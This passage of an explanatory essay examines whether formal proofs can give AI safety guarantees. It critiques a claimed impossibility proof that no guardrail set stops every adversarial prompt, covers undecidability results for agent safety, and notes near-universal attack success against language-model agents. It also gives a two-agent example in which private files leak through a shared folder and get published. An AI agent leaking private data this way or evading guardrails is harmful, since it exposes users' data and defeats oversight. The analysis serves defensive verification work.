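Dickson also expected AI to give little help with serious threats until it became superintelligent. Dickson accepted that AI might speed up proofs, but saw modelling and specification as the larger obstacles. One defender predicted that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as a PhD mathematician, which would make many safety applications possible.

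The defender was right about software. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that formal verification was long too expensive for almost everyone, and Claude has now applied it to 123 libraries. But those proofs are about compiled code, which follows exact rules that people designed. They provide little evidence about whether AI can produce an equally exact model of a virus or a society, so Dickson's distinction between proving and modelling still stands.

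The FAR.AI talk also supports building verified software, but not as a replacement for work on AI safety. One reason it gives is that a plan to build verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

Dickson's last objection is that a buyer with a valid proof still has to find out whether the machine they have is the one the proof describes, with no hidden circuits or manufacturing defects. For software, fingerprints like the one Vehicle stores for a network file partly solve this problem. But someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot take the fingerprint of a file on the company's computers. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need intensive and continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to allow.

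### Do impossibility theorems rule out such guarantees?

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. If the proof applied to all safety measures, the contracts in the earlier sections would be pointless.

The proof is by Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem in a form due to Gregory Chaitin. It starts from a policy that forbids certain prompts. There are infinitely many of them, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. The statements in question have the form

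"every program that outputs x is longer than n bits"

where x is a forbidden prompt. There are only finitely many programs of at most n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

Now suppose that, for every n, the checker accepts a proof of at least one such statement. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepts a proof of such a statement about some prompt x, and output x. This program consists of some fixed code and the number n. If n is a million, it takes 20 bits to write down, so with 10,000 bits of fixed code the whole program is 10,020 bits long. It outputs x, but the checker has accepted a proof that no program that short can do so. This contradiction means that for large n the checker accepts no proof of any of these statements, even though infinitely many are true.

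This argument about compression is sound, but Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from it. The unprovable statement is that no short program can produce a certain prompt, which is separate from whether the prompt is dangerous or will get through a filter. For example, a chatbot that answers ten fixed questions and blocks everything else lets no forbidden prompt through, even though there are infinitely many such prompts and still unprovable statements about them.

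Vassilev states a second version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. That version fails for statements of this kind because a length limit leaves only finitely many prompts. A checker could in principle contain a table with the length of the shortest program for each prompt, and use it to confirm every true statement. No computer could store such a table, but the obstacle is practical rather than logical.

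NIST concludes from the proof that developers should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This advice is sensible even without the proof, and Vassilev's examples support it better than the theorem does. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the filter's only evidence is the wording. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which attacks on language-model agents succeeded almost every time.

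None of this affects a fixed contract for a bounded component. The car's contract concerns two readings in a limited range, and a verifier can determine whether a particular network satisfies it. A universal rule such as "never help anyone cause harm" has no comparable formula, so attackers can look for exceptions. The information-flow guarantee for LLMbda covers every possible wording of an attack because it restricts where untrusted data can go and doesn't depend on interpreting that data.

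Undecidability results are closer to the behaviour of real agents. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that when agents combine a fixed language model with a general-purpose computer, no algorithm can predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of verifying simple networks.

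Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a single method that works for all agents, but not a proof about one agent with restricted tools. The theorem in the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) is limited in the same way. A gatekeeper can stay safe without certifying every safe program if it rejects any program that it cannot prove safe, though this makes it less useful.

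People have drawn overly broad conclusions from such theorems before. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. Many popular summaries took this to mean that it is impossible to design complex AI systems that have no unintended consequences. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk disputes this and points out that such a reading would undermine the established field of formal verification.

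Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. For example, suppose one agent can read private files but has no internet access, and another cannot open private files but publishes whatever appears in a shared folder. If the first agent writes private data to the folder, the second will publish it. Contracts are designed to catch this before anyone runs the agents. The second agent's contract assumes that the folder contains nothing private, and the first agent's contract does not guarantee this, so the wiring check fails. The check works only if the diagram includes the folder.
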